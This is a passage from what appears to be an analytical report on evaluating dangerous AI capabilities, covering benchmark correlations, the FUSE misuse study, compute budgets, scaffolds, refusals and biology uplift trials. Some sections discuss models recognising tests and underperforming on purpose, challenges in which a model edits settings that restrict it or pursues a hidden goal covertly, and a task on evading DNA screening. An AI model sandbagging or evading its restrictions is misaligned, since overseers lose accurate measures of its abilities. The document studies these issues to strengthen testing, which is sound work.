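To measure shared error, an analyst first has to remove the shared ability. Kearns tried removing the effect of model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), from the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 once he subtracted the score that each model's size would predict. The 0.48 still can't go into the effective-number formula, because models of the same size also differ in ability, for instance when one has better training data.

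Kearns mainly criticizes ordinary factor models for ignoring the size of the AI models, so that the general factor they find is largely a stand-in for size. He separately objects that principal components leave no room for measurement error and so treat a test's quirks as part of the AI models' abilities. In his alternative, the structured capabilities model, size influences several underlying capabilities. These determine the scores along an S-shaped curve, and each test has its own error.

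The objection about measurement error is sound, but the evidence for the alternative is mixed. In an ordinary factor model of Kearns's data, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In his own model, three substantial factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version that kept the S-shaped curve and left out size produced almost the same split, so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. All three factors in his model still rose with size. When he predicted scores on tasks he had held back, his model's average error was 1.16, against 1.47 for a method based on principal components, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Larger models may also really be better at everything, in which case a factor that rises with size does measure ability.

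Another approach is to remove the general factor and examine the residuals, the parts of the scores it doesn't explain. In Krakauer's five-benchmark table, seven of the ten residual correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the method would give a similar average anyway. The first component weights the five tests almost equally, so once it is removed, each model's five residuals must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above expectation on one test must be below it on others. When five quantities with equal variance sum to zero, their average correlation is exactly −0.25. Factor analysis largely avoids this problem because it leaves each test's specific part in place.

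The positive residual correlations are more informative because they go against that built-in tendency. The residual correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, and 0.53 between school arithmetic and coding. This gives a developer with a suite of such tests some reason not to count either pair as two separate findings. But the samples are small and the pattern isn't stable. For mathematics and science, the residual correlation fell from 0.92 among models from the year to March 2024 to 0.13 among models from the following six months.

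Residuals also can't distinguish a narrow skill from a shared fault. Arithmetic and coding residuals might be correlated because both tasks require careful step-by-step work, which is a real ability of the models, or because the same formatting problem lowers some models' scores on both, which is an error in the tests.

Repeated runs could separate correlation caused by the test set-up from correlation caused by the model's ability. Testers would run the whole suite on one model many times, changing the prompt, tools, computing budget or grader between runs but using the same configuration for every test in a run. The model's ability stays fixed, so if two scores rise and fall together across runs, the set-up must be the cause. That correlation could go into the effective-number formula, provided that the configurations reflect the testers' real uncertainty about which one is right, but it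 would not capture a fault present in every configuration.

Repeating a test without changing anything measures only chance variation, which can still be large. Haznitrama and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same image-based memory task three times. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

### Knowledge, safeguards and severity

Most of the tests in these tables measure general skills. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, instead studied chemical and biological misuse, using twelve commercial models and three kinds of measurement:

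- For knowledge, each model answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions, mostly on ordinary biology and chemistry.
- For resistance to misuse, an automated attacker put increasing pressure on the model over five rounds in each of 298 scenarios, and a grader scored how well its defences held.
- For severity, each model received 200 open-ended requests, and the grader scored how usable the harmful content was whenever the model complied.

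Individual models had very different profiles:

| Model | Biology questions correct | Chemistry questions correct | Resistance (0–100) | Severity when it complied (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 78.2% | 75.7% | 89.9 | 73.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 78.6% | 99.6 | 78.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.8% | 71.7% | 60.2 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 88.2% | 79.5% | 96.3 | 72.8 |

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost equal knowledge but were nearly 30 points apart in resistance. Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the highest resistance of all twelve models but also produced the most severe content when it complied.

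Across the twelve models, knowledge had a rank correlation of 0.56 with resistance and 0.47 with severity, and resistance and severity correlated at 0.33. These correlations are lower than most between general benchmarks, but they don't show that the three measurements are unrelated. With twelve models, a correlation has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant, and the confidence interval for resistance and severity runs from −0.28 to 0.78. Severity also varied by less than 9 points across the models, so grading errors could easily obscure a real relationship.

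Jin and colleagues treat knowledge, resistance and severity as dimensions of dangerous capability, but only knowledge is a capability in the sense that matters for a capability threshold. Resistance measures safeguards. Severity reflects both capability and safeguards, because it depends on what the model can write but counts only the requests that its safeguards let through. There is no reason to expect safeguards to improve automatically as a model learns more science, so the gap between knowledge and resistance doesn't mean that two capability tests would diverge in the same way.

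The resistance score measures more than the model's own behavior. Three of the Claude models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of turns, probably because a filter outside the model removed the reply, and the scoring counted these empty replies as successful refusals. In the scenarios where Claude Opus 4 answered every turn, its resistance was 69.4 instead of 89.9. A developer assessing what a model could do without its safeguards should leave this score out of the verdict, though it matters for judging the risk from the released product.

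The study also compares hazardous knowledge with general knowledge. Of the 3,773 questions, 304 concern specific hazards and the rest cover background science. The models ranked almost exactly the same on those 304 questions as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.93. This suggests that a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge adds little to a general science test for ranking models.

That result applies only to one kind of test, because all the questions come from the same collection and have the same format. Of the 304 questions, 265 are about chemistry, so the result provides little evidence about biology and none about practical tasks such as designing DNA fragments. Rankings also don't show how high the models scored. Eleven of the twelve models scored lower on the hazardous questions than on the full set, by up to 7.3 percentage points, and a difference of that size could decide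 whether a model meets a fixed cut-off.

*FUSE* also has a real example of an error that correlations can't detect. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, graded both resistance and severity. Three human experts graded 50 items of each kind, and the model's rank correlation with their average was 0.78 for resistance and 0.63 for severity. But its scores were 23.8 points higher than theirs for resistance and 18.4 points higher for severity, so it made the safeguards look stronger and the harmful content look worse than the experts thought they were. Jin and colleagues sensibly use GPT-4o-mini's scores only to compare models.

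### What a pooled score leaves out

If most benchmarks reflect one general factor, it makes sense to combine their scores into a single number. The simplest way is to average them, but *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) points out that a plain average treats easy and hard items as interchangeable. Averages also aren't directly comparable when models have taken different tests, as they usually have.

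The Epoch Capabilities Index deals with both problems. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it draws on nearly 40 benchmarks. Each model has one capability value, C, and Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that converts this value into an expected score. In its basic form, the curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The fitting procedure chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best match all the known scores together. A model that has taken only hard tests can then share a scale with one that has taken only easy tests, as long as other models link the two sets. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes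 the underlying method, calls it an early attempt.

A model's value on the index is useful background for a capability verdict, because a model that is better at nearly everything is probably also better at the dangerous task. But the index is designed to measure what the benchmarks have in common, so it gives little weight to an ability that only one of them tests. Suppose that 40 benchmarks have equally steep curves and a model's capability is the average of the values they imply. If its score on one benchmark jumps from 10% to 90% and nothing else changes, its overall capability rises only enough to lift its expected score on a benchmark of average difficulty from 50% to 52.7%. If the benchmark that jumped was the only test of a bottleneck step in an attack, the index would barely change even though the improvement had made the attack possible.

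A model's average score on general benchmarks can be almost useless for predicting a specific skill. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models on visual pattern puzzles and found a correlation of only 0.09 between the puzzle scores and the models' averages on 11 general benchmarks. The puzzle scores had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual reasoning, although only six models had taken both.

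Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component in Epoch's data, named after Anthropic's Claude models. Models that rank high on it are good at agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps with tools, but weak at vision and mathematics. The component is only borderline significant. But carrying out a cyberattack is an agentic task, and some virology tests require reading images, so two models with the same value on the index could pose quite different risks in cybersecurity and virology.

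A pooled score can also help testers find faulty results. If it predicts that a model will score 80% on a virology test but the model scores 30%, testers should check for refusals, missing tools and deliberate underperformance before they treat the low score as evidence of a real weakness.

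## Experiments on the test set-up that a whole suite shares

Testers can look for faults in the shared set-up by changing it and rerunning the same tasks. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, the first score partly measured the set-up. Such experiments also give an idea of how far scores across the suite could move together.

### Computing budget

The broadest recent experiment varied how much computing a model may use while it works on a task. Testers usually measure this in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The researchers work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. They used one scaffold, the software that lets a model work in steps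 and use tools, and raised the token limit well above the usual one on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit (upper end) | Limit in the experiment | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
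| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The average for FrontierMath has a margin of plus or minus 11 points because it comes from only 12 problems. The small gains on the two software benchmarks depend on the starting point, since their usual limits are already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens and reports that increasing this to 10 million raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%.

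A test's format is a poor guide to how much a larger budget will change its scores. Models answer both Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench without tools, yet a larger budget raised scores on the first by 12 points and barely changed them on the second. Security tests differ too. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that a larger budget helped on Cybench, the set of hacking exercises that Murray and colleagues used, but made no meaningful difference on a benchmark of defensive work. The paper applied lower spending limits retrospectively to finished runs, so the scores it compared came from the same run and luck could not explain the difference between them.

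McFadyen and colleagues also analysed results for ten models on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag exercises. All ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a separate experiment with Irregular, in which models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

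The token budget could change a verdict. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, a leading model succeeds 80% of the time on cyber tasks that would take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, it has the same success rate on tasks that would take roughly 14 hours. A developer who set the danger level at 8 hours would reach opposite conclusions from the two budgets.

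A low token limit biases results downward by turning some successes into failures, but it doesn't affect every task. AISI finds that the tokens a task needs rise with the time a person would need, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the length of a task would raise its token use by between 62% and 100%. AISI's example of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one is a steeper rise than those exponents allow, so the relationship is better treated as a tendency than as a formula. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model finished The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. A fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and in a cyber suite those are often the tasks closest to a real attack.

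Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so the same token limit leads to a larger underestimate of their ability. This error is largest for the models most likely to be dangerous. Using short tasks can avoid the error, but short tasks measure less of what an attacker would have to do.

Some evaluators deliberately set a low token limit. AISI limits its narrow cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens because success rates would otherwise be too high for it to calculate time horizons. The limit makes models comparable, but a failure under it is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. The cost of using more tokens would not deter many attackers, since at 50 million tokens the average run in AISI's experiment cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Evaluators' costs are high because they repeat many tasks many times.

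### Attempts and the rule for counting successes

In 2025, Google recalculated Gemini 2.5 Pro's published score on RE-Bench, raising it from about 0.15 to 0.73. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research challenges from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and it was Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability. A score of 0 represents the weak solution the model starts from, and 1 represents a good human solution. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated in May, gives the new score and attributes the correction to METR's method of calculation. The card's text still puts the model's average at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance, which fits the older score.

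*Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report that followed, explains that the model gets a total of 32 hours for each challenge, divided into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Google drew many random samples of that size from a larger set of runs and used the best score in each sample. The best score from many runs can be far above the average. If a single run had a 5% chance of matching the human solution, 43 independent runs would have an 89% chance of matching it at least once.

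Google reached the same verdict in both reports but changed its argument for it. In the May card, it argued that the model was still far from human performance. In the later report, it found that the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions, and argued that this was still below the alert threshold. Google had set that threshold above human performance because the challenges are short and need little background knowledge, so it expected AI systems to match people on them especially early. That is a reasonable view of the tasks, but anyone who had accepted the verdict because the model was far behind people needed a new reason to accept it.

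Taking the best of many attempts is fair only if the user could recognise the best one. Google averaged the scores on one RE-Bench challenge because the model couldn't see its score there and so couldn't have chosen its best run. McFadyen and colleagues tested how much such information helps by letting models submit up to 999 answers in a run and, in half the runs, telling them whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, it added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks, although resubmission raised scores on all five.

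Their scoring gave credit for any correct answer in a run, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then abandoned it.

The number of attempts can therefore bias a suite's results either way. A hacker often learns at once whether an exploit worked and can try again, so a single attempt understates the danger. Someone following a virology protocol may discover a mistake only after long laboratory work, so crediting the best of 40 protocols would overstate how much the model helped. Applying the same rule to both kinds of task will probably bias the results for one of them.

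Giving models different numbers of attempts can also distort comparisons between them. On its key-skills cyber benchmark, Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and the other models 10 to 30. A model that solves a challenge 3% of the time has a 26% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 60% in 30 and 78% in 50. Some of the reported improvement could therefore come from the extra attempts.

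Results from repeated attempts at the same task are strongly correlated. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a study of training models for security work, reports that the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an openly available model, solved 2.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark with one attempt and 3.0% with two. These figures imply that a second attempt succeeded only about 1% of the time after a failure, but about half the time after a success. A second attempt reduces the effect of bad luck on tasks the model can sometimes solve, but it adds little information about the many tasks it cannot.

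### Tools, scaffolds and graders

Changing the tools and prompts can matter even more, as the earlier case of GPT-4 Turbo and memory flaws showed. In another example, Anthropic measured scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7, on a subset of RE-Bench's challenges. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two organisations' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, and the set-ups may have differed in time limits or scoring as well as tools, so the scaffold may explain only part of the gap between the organisations.

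AISI and Irregular faced the same difficulty in their budget experiment. To help models work for longer, AISI gave them a tool that condenses the history of a run when it becomes too long. The two organisations say that they can't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's precisely. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the model must account for part of the effect.

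A poor scaffold usually lowers scores on every test that uses it. Multiple-choice questions answered without tools are not affected. The same task run in another team's scaffold might also be unaffected, unless both teams copied the same design. AISI reports that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and between tasks, so evaluators can't choose the best scaffold once and keep using it.

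Graders can raise scores as well as lower them. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini graded Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, while programs checked the answers on the other benchmarks. If GPT-4o-mini graded too generously or too strictly, it could distort the scores on both of those benchmarks without affecting the others. HealthBench scores may also have stayed flat partly because the grader missed improvements in the answers. Regrading the existing answers with a second grader could test this without rerunning the models.

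### Fine-tuning and refusals

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow kind of work, changes the model itself. *Cyber-Zero* compared Qwen3-14B before and after fine-tuning on synthetic records of models working through hacking challenges:

| | Solved with one attempt | Solved with two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 7.7% | 9.6% |

A second attempt added one percentage point to the original model's score, while fine-tuning added 5.7. The fine-tuned model scored higher at every number of attempts up to five. More attempts would therefore have been a poor substitute for fine-tuning, at least for this small model. The size of the effect may be quite different for larger models.

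Such a gain is harder to interpret, because training may bring out an ability the model already had or teach it a new one, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. The difference hardly matters if attackers can obtain the model's weights (the numbers that define it), because they could do the same training. If they can reach the model only through a company's website, the fine-tuned score may overstate what they could get from it. Leaving out fine-tuning usually biases results downwards, and tests that use the same untuned model all share the omission.

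Refusals also lower capability scores, but mainly on tasks that look harmful, so they would have little effect on tests of ordinary programming or machine-learning research. Testers can bound the error by counting refusals separately. Suppose a model answers 40% of virology questions correctly, answers 35% wrongly and refuses 25%. Without refusals, its score could be anywhere from 40% to 65%, and it would be 53% if the model did as well on the refused questions as on the others. If the threshold is 60%, the developer can't call the result negative.

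This calculation fails if the model refuses silently by giving a vague or deliberately weak answer. A better check is to run the same tasks on a helpful-only version, which has been trained not to refuse. SecureBio's DNA-screening task showed this, but one task doesn't indicate how much a typical suite's results would change. The training that removes refusals might also weaken the model. Testers can check for this by giving both versions harmless tasks from the same field, on which they should score similarly if the training did no damage.

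### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises that it is being tested. This doesn't necessarily change its capability scores, but the model might then deliberately underperform across the whole suite. More tokens and better tools wouldn't help, because the model would not be using the ones it already had. A differently built test would avoid the problem only if the model didn't recognise it as a test or wasn't inclined to underperform on it.

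Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on related abilities, including 11 challenges on situational awareness. These test whether a model can reason about its own position in a computer system and act on that reasoning, for example by changing a settings file that restricts it. The model attempted each challenge 50 times. It never succeeded at eight of them, and its best success rate on the other three was 42%. Google counts two of the 11 as solved, along with two of five challenges in which the model had to pursue a hidden goal without raising suspicion.

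These results make an elaborate deception by that model less likely, but they don't measure how often it recognises an evaluation. A model might recognise a test from the wording of the task and still be unable to change its own settings. The results also come from a model from the first half of 2025, and later models are far more capable. A model that was holding back throughout the suite could have held back on these challenges too, so low scores on them can't prove that its other low scores reflect its real ability.

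Testers would need to know whether a model's recognition of tests varies between runs of the same task, as well as how often it happens. Suppose a model can do a task half the time, recognises 80% of test runs, and fails on purpose whenever it recognises one. A single attempt then succeeds 10% of the time. If recognition varies at random from run to run, ten attempts will produce at least one success 65% of the time. But if recognition depends on a clue in the task, with an 80% chance that the model notices it in all ten attempts and a 20% chance that it notices it in none of them, they will produce at least one success only 20% of the time.

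The most direct check is to read what the model did. Google used both AI and human review to examine its test runs. For RE-Bench, reviewers examined the best, median and lowest-scoring runs. For each set of cyber challenges, they examined at least one successful attempt, or a failed one if none succeeded. They looked for obvious cheating and found none. This is a sensible way to catch false positives, but reading successes can't reveal whether a model failed on purpose. Reviewers concerned about underperformance should also read the failures, especially on tasks easier than others the model has solved, although a deliberate mistake may look like an accidental one.

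Fine-tuning on correct solutions is another check, since it might recover an ability the model was withholding. But a higher score afterwards wouldn't prove that the model had withheld anything. Qwen3's score also rose after training, and nothing suggests that it had been underperforming on purpose.

### Which changes make a second result informative

A second negative result adds the most assurance when it comes from a set-up that removes the likeliest explanations for the first. In the earlier ten-test example, a shared set-up had a 10% chance of being broken. Suppose that this consists of a 4% chance that the budget is too small, a 3% chance that a tool is missing, a 2% chance of silent refusals and a 1% chance of deliberate underperformance, with only one fault possible at a time. The developer then runs a second round of tests. If each change fully corrects its fault and introduces no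 new one, the most that negative results from the two rounds can reduce the odds of the capability is:

| What the second round changes | Chance that one fault spoils both rounds | Largest possible reduction in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks only | 10% | 10 times |
| Tasks and budget | 6% | 17 times |
| Tasks, budget and tools | 3% | 33 times |
| Tasks, budget, tools and a helpful-only version | 1% | 100 times |

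New tasks alone don't raise the limit, even if they cover another subject. In the last row, the remaining 1% is deliberate underperformance, which none of these changes addresses. The percentages are invented. A real developer would have to estimate its own, but even rough estimates would help it decide what to change first. The budget would be an obvious candidate for a long hacking task, while a helpful-only version should come first for virology questions with many refusals.

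If testers change the budget, tools and model version together and the score jumps, they know the first set-up was inadequate but not which change mattered. Changing one thing at a time lets them identify the cause, but they may miss a fault that shows up only when several things change together. For example, a larger budget may do nothing until the scaffold can manage a longer history. When the purpose is to rule out a capability, it makes sense to try the strongest combination first and investigate the cause of any improvement afterwards.

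Testers can also plot the score against the budget. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. If the curve is still rising at the limit, testers can infer little from a negative result about what the model could do with a larger budget. A flat curve is more reassuring, but only about the budget. McFadyen and colleagues point out that scores can also level off because of other limits in the set-up. For example, a missing tool could keep the score at zero at every budget.

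### What a planted capability can prove

In a planted-capability check, testers give a model an ability, usually by training a copy of it, and see whether the suite detects the ability. Ideally, the people running the suite don't know which copies have it. Unlike the separate reference model discussed earlier, a copy of the model under test can reveal faults specific to that model, such as a tool it can't operate.

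If the suite detects the planted ability, its tools, environment and grader can register at least one real success. Establishing a high detection rate takes many successes. If the suite detects the ability in all ten independently prepared copies, testers can be 95% confident only that it would do so in at least 74% of such copies. To be equally confident of a 99% detection rate, they would need about 300 copies without a miss. Ten copies trained in the same way on the same material don't count as ten independent ones.

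A suite can also pass this check when its token budget is too small. A copy that has learned the solution to a hacking task may carry it out in a few thousand tokens, while a model that had to work it out might need tens of millions. The suite would then detect the planted ability but miss the natural one.

Testers can study underperformance in a similar way, by training a copy of the model to hide a known ability and asking evaluators to uncover it. If the evaluators succeed, they have shown that their methods work against that kind of concealment, but not against concealment that arose during ordinary training, which might depend on different cues or be harder to undo. Finding a planted ability also gives no evidence about whether the original model has an ability of its own to hide.

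A failed check is stronger evidence, if the planting worked. Testers can confirm that it did by having the copy use the ability outside the suite. If the copy succeeds there but the suite reports a negative, the suite has missed an ability that the copy had. Earlier negative results for the same ability from that set-up should then carry little weight until the testers find the fault.

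## Trials with people set against automated tests

Changing the set-up can reveal more of a model's abilities, but it can't show how much the model would help a person. An attacker has to ask useful questions, recognise bad answers and, in biology, do the physical work. Uplift trials test the person and the model together, so they can check the assumption behind most automated tests that a model with a higher score would help its user more.

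Two research teams published biology trials in February 2026, both using models from around mid-2025. In a laboratory, novices with models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. On computer-based problems, access to models more than tripled novices' accuracy.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use language models as well. The second group could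 choose any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some requests.

The tasks used harmless materials to model reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

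| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (preliminary task) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
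| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and the people with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference was significant. This is some evidence of a benefit, but the researchers made several comparisons and did not correct for that.

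They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The steps are far from independent, because someone who never starts a task misses every step in it, and an early lead carries through to the later steps. The 21 results are therefore much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. A statistical analysis that treats each person's furthest step in a task as one result gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress.

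### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five with the internet alone and four with models. Two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. At those rates, a trial of this size would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%.

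The result is still evidence, and we can estimate its strength with a likelihood ratio. If models doubled the odds of success, about two-thirds of the successes should have come from the group that had them. The chance that exactly four of nine would come from that group is then about 10%, compared with 25% if models made no difference, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.4. If automated tests had left a developer 70% sure that models double the odds, with no effect as the only alternative, the developer should still be 49% sure after the trial. If the hypothesis were instead that models triple the odds, the developer's confidence should fall from 70% to 27%.

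A finding of "no significant difference" like this one would therefore be unsurprising if models made no difference, but also fairly unsurprising if they gave a moderate amount of help. A developer who records the trial simply as a negative result would overstate the evidence that models don't help.

To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues later fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related and allows for differences in participants' skill. Under these assumptions, AI models multiply the chance of success on a typical reverse-genetics task by an estimated 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which runs from a 26% reduction in success to a 162% increase. The probability of at least some benefit is 85.5%.

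The interval is wide because few people succeeded at the harder tasks. It also covers new people and a new task, and five tasks provide little information about how much the effect varies between tasks. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is useful but doesn't replace the test they had planned.

Applying the factor of 1.42 separately to each step of an attack would be a mistake. Over three steps, that would multiply the chance of success by 2.9, but the Bayesian model estimates a factor of only 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. One reason is that people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the others. The tasks also differ, and there was no sign in the trial that AI models helped with molecular cloning.

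### Novices answering the automated tests' questions

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of automated tests. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer coding and design tasks, usually one each, with or without models. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which were also available in the laboratory trial.

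Models raised average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4 times. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% with the internet alone and 41.3% with models, while experts scored 31.0%. The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. On a test of molecular biology techniques, experts scored 32.5%, higher than the 25.3% for novices with models.

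Models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The best model scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, nearly twice the score of novices with models. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading reasoning model in the original study of the Virology Capabilities Test outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Novices answering the same test with models did only slightly better than experts, and the laboratory trial did not establish that models helped in completing its core tasks. A developer who looked only at the reasoning model's score would expect mid-2025 models to be a great help in a virology laboratory.

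In the trial on test questions, the same ten people supplied all the novice results on six of the eight test sets, so those results depend heavily on how these people used the models. A few participants found some of the questions for Humanity's Last Exam published in full online, which may partly explain why novices with models scored higher on that test than any model alone.

On a long virology task, novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models didn't help because both groups had already received the key research paper. If they are right, models may have helped on other tasks partly by finding the right source, and they would be less useful to an attacker who already had it.

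### Why the trials disagree

Small samples probably can't explain the whole disagreement. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core laboratory tasks by 4.16, about four-fifths of the successes should have come from the group with models, and the chance of that group producing no more than four of the nine successes would be less than 2%. At an odds ratio of 2.63, the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' interval, that chance would be about 7%. Pooling the two trials would make sense if they differed only by chance, but they probably measured different effects, so their average might not describe either kind of work.

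The most obvious difference is in the tasks. A test question describes the problem, and many of the tests also list possible answers. In a laboratory, people have to notice that something has gone wrong before they can ask about it. If this explains the gap, the results don't conflict, and a developer should use them to estimate different steps in a risk model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

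Hands-on skill could also be a bottleneck, although the details of the trial don't fit this explanation very well. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult for people without a teacher, because it requires sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells. But more than half of the internet group succeeded at it, and it was the task on which models most clearly seemed to help. In molecular cloning, participants also had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and models often gave them wrong ones, so part of the bottleneck was bad information. If hands-on skill is a bottleneck, the laboratory result should outweigh high test scores when a developer judges the risk from novices working alone.

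Laboratory robots may also let some users get around a lack of manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write code for these robots. In three experiments, a robot running scripts from OpenAI's o4-mini-high assembled DNA with the expected sequences. The laboratory result may therefore not apply to a team that has such a robot and can operate it.

Another explanation is that novices can't get all the useful information the models could provide. On an ABC-Bench task that involves evading DNA screening, Liu and colleagues found that every model they tested, working as an agent, outscored the median expert, but Zhang and colleagues' novices scored zero with or without models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, although a picture can be the easiest way to show what went wrong. Using models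 more doesn't seem to be enough, since heavier users did no better at cell culture.

If this is the main cause, the laboratory trial could greatly understate what a skilled user would get from the models because its participants were untrained, just as an automated test does when elicitation is poor. A developer judging the risk from trained users should then give less weight to the trial and more to automated tests with strong elicitation. The gap could also close without a new model, as people get better at using existing ones.

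The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that experience changed how much models helped with cell culture, but nobody in their trial had much experience.

A trial could help separate these explanations by adding a third group, made up of novices who follow instructions that an expert obtained from the model. If they did much better than novices who questioned the model themselves, the main problem would be getting the information out of the model. If they did equally badly, manual skill or errors in the model's advice would be more likely explanations.

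### Which errors trials share with automated tests

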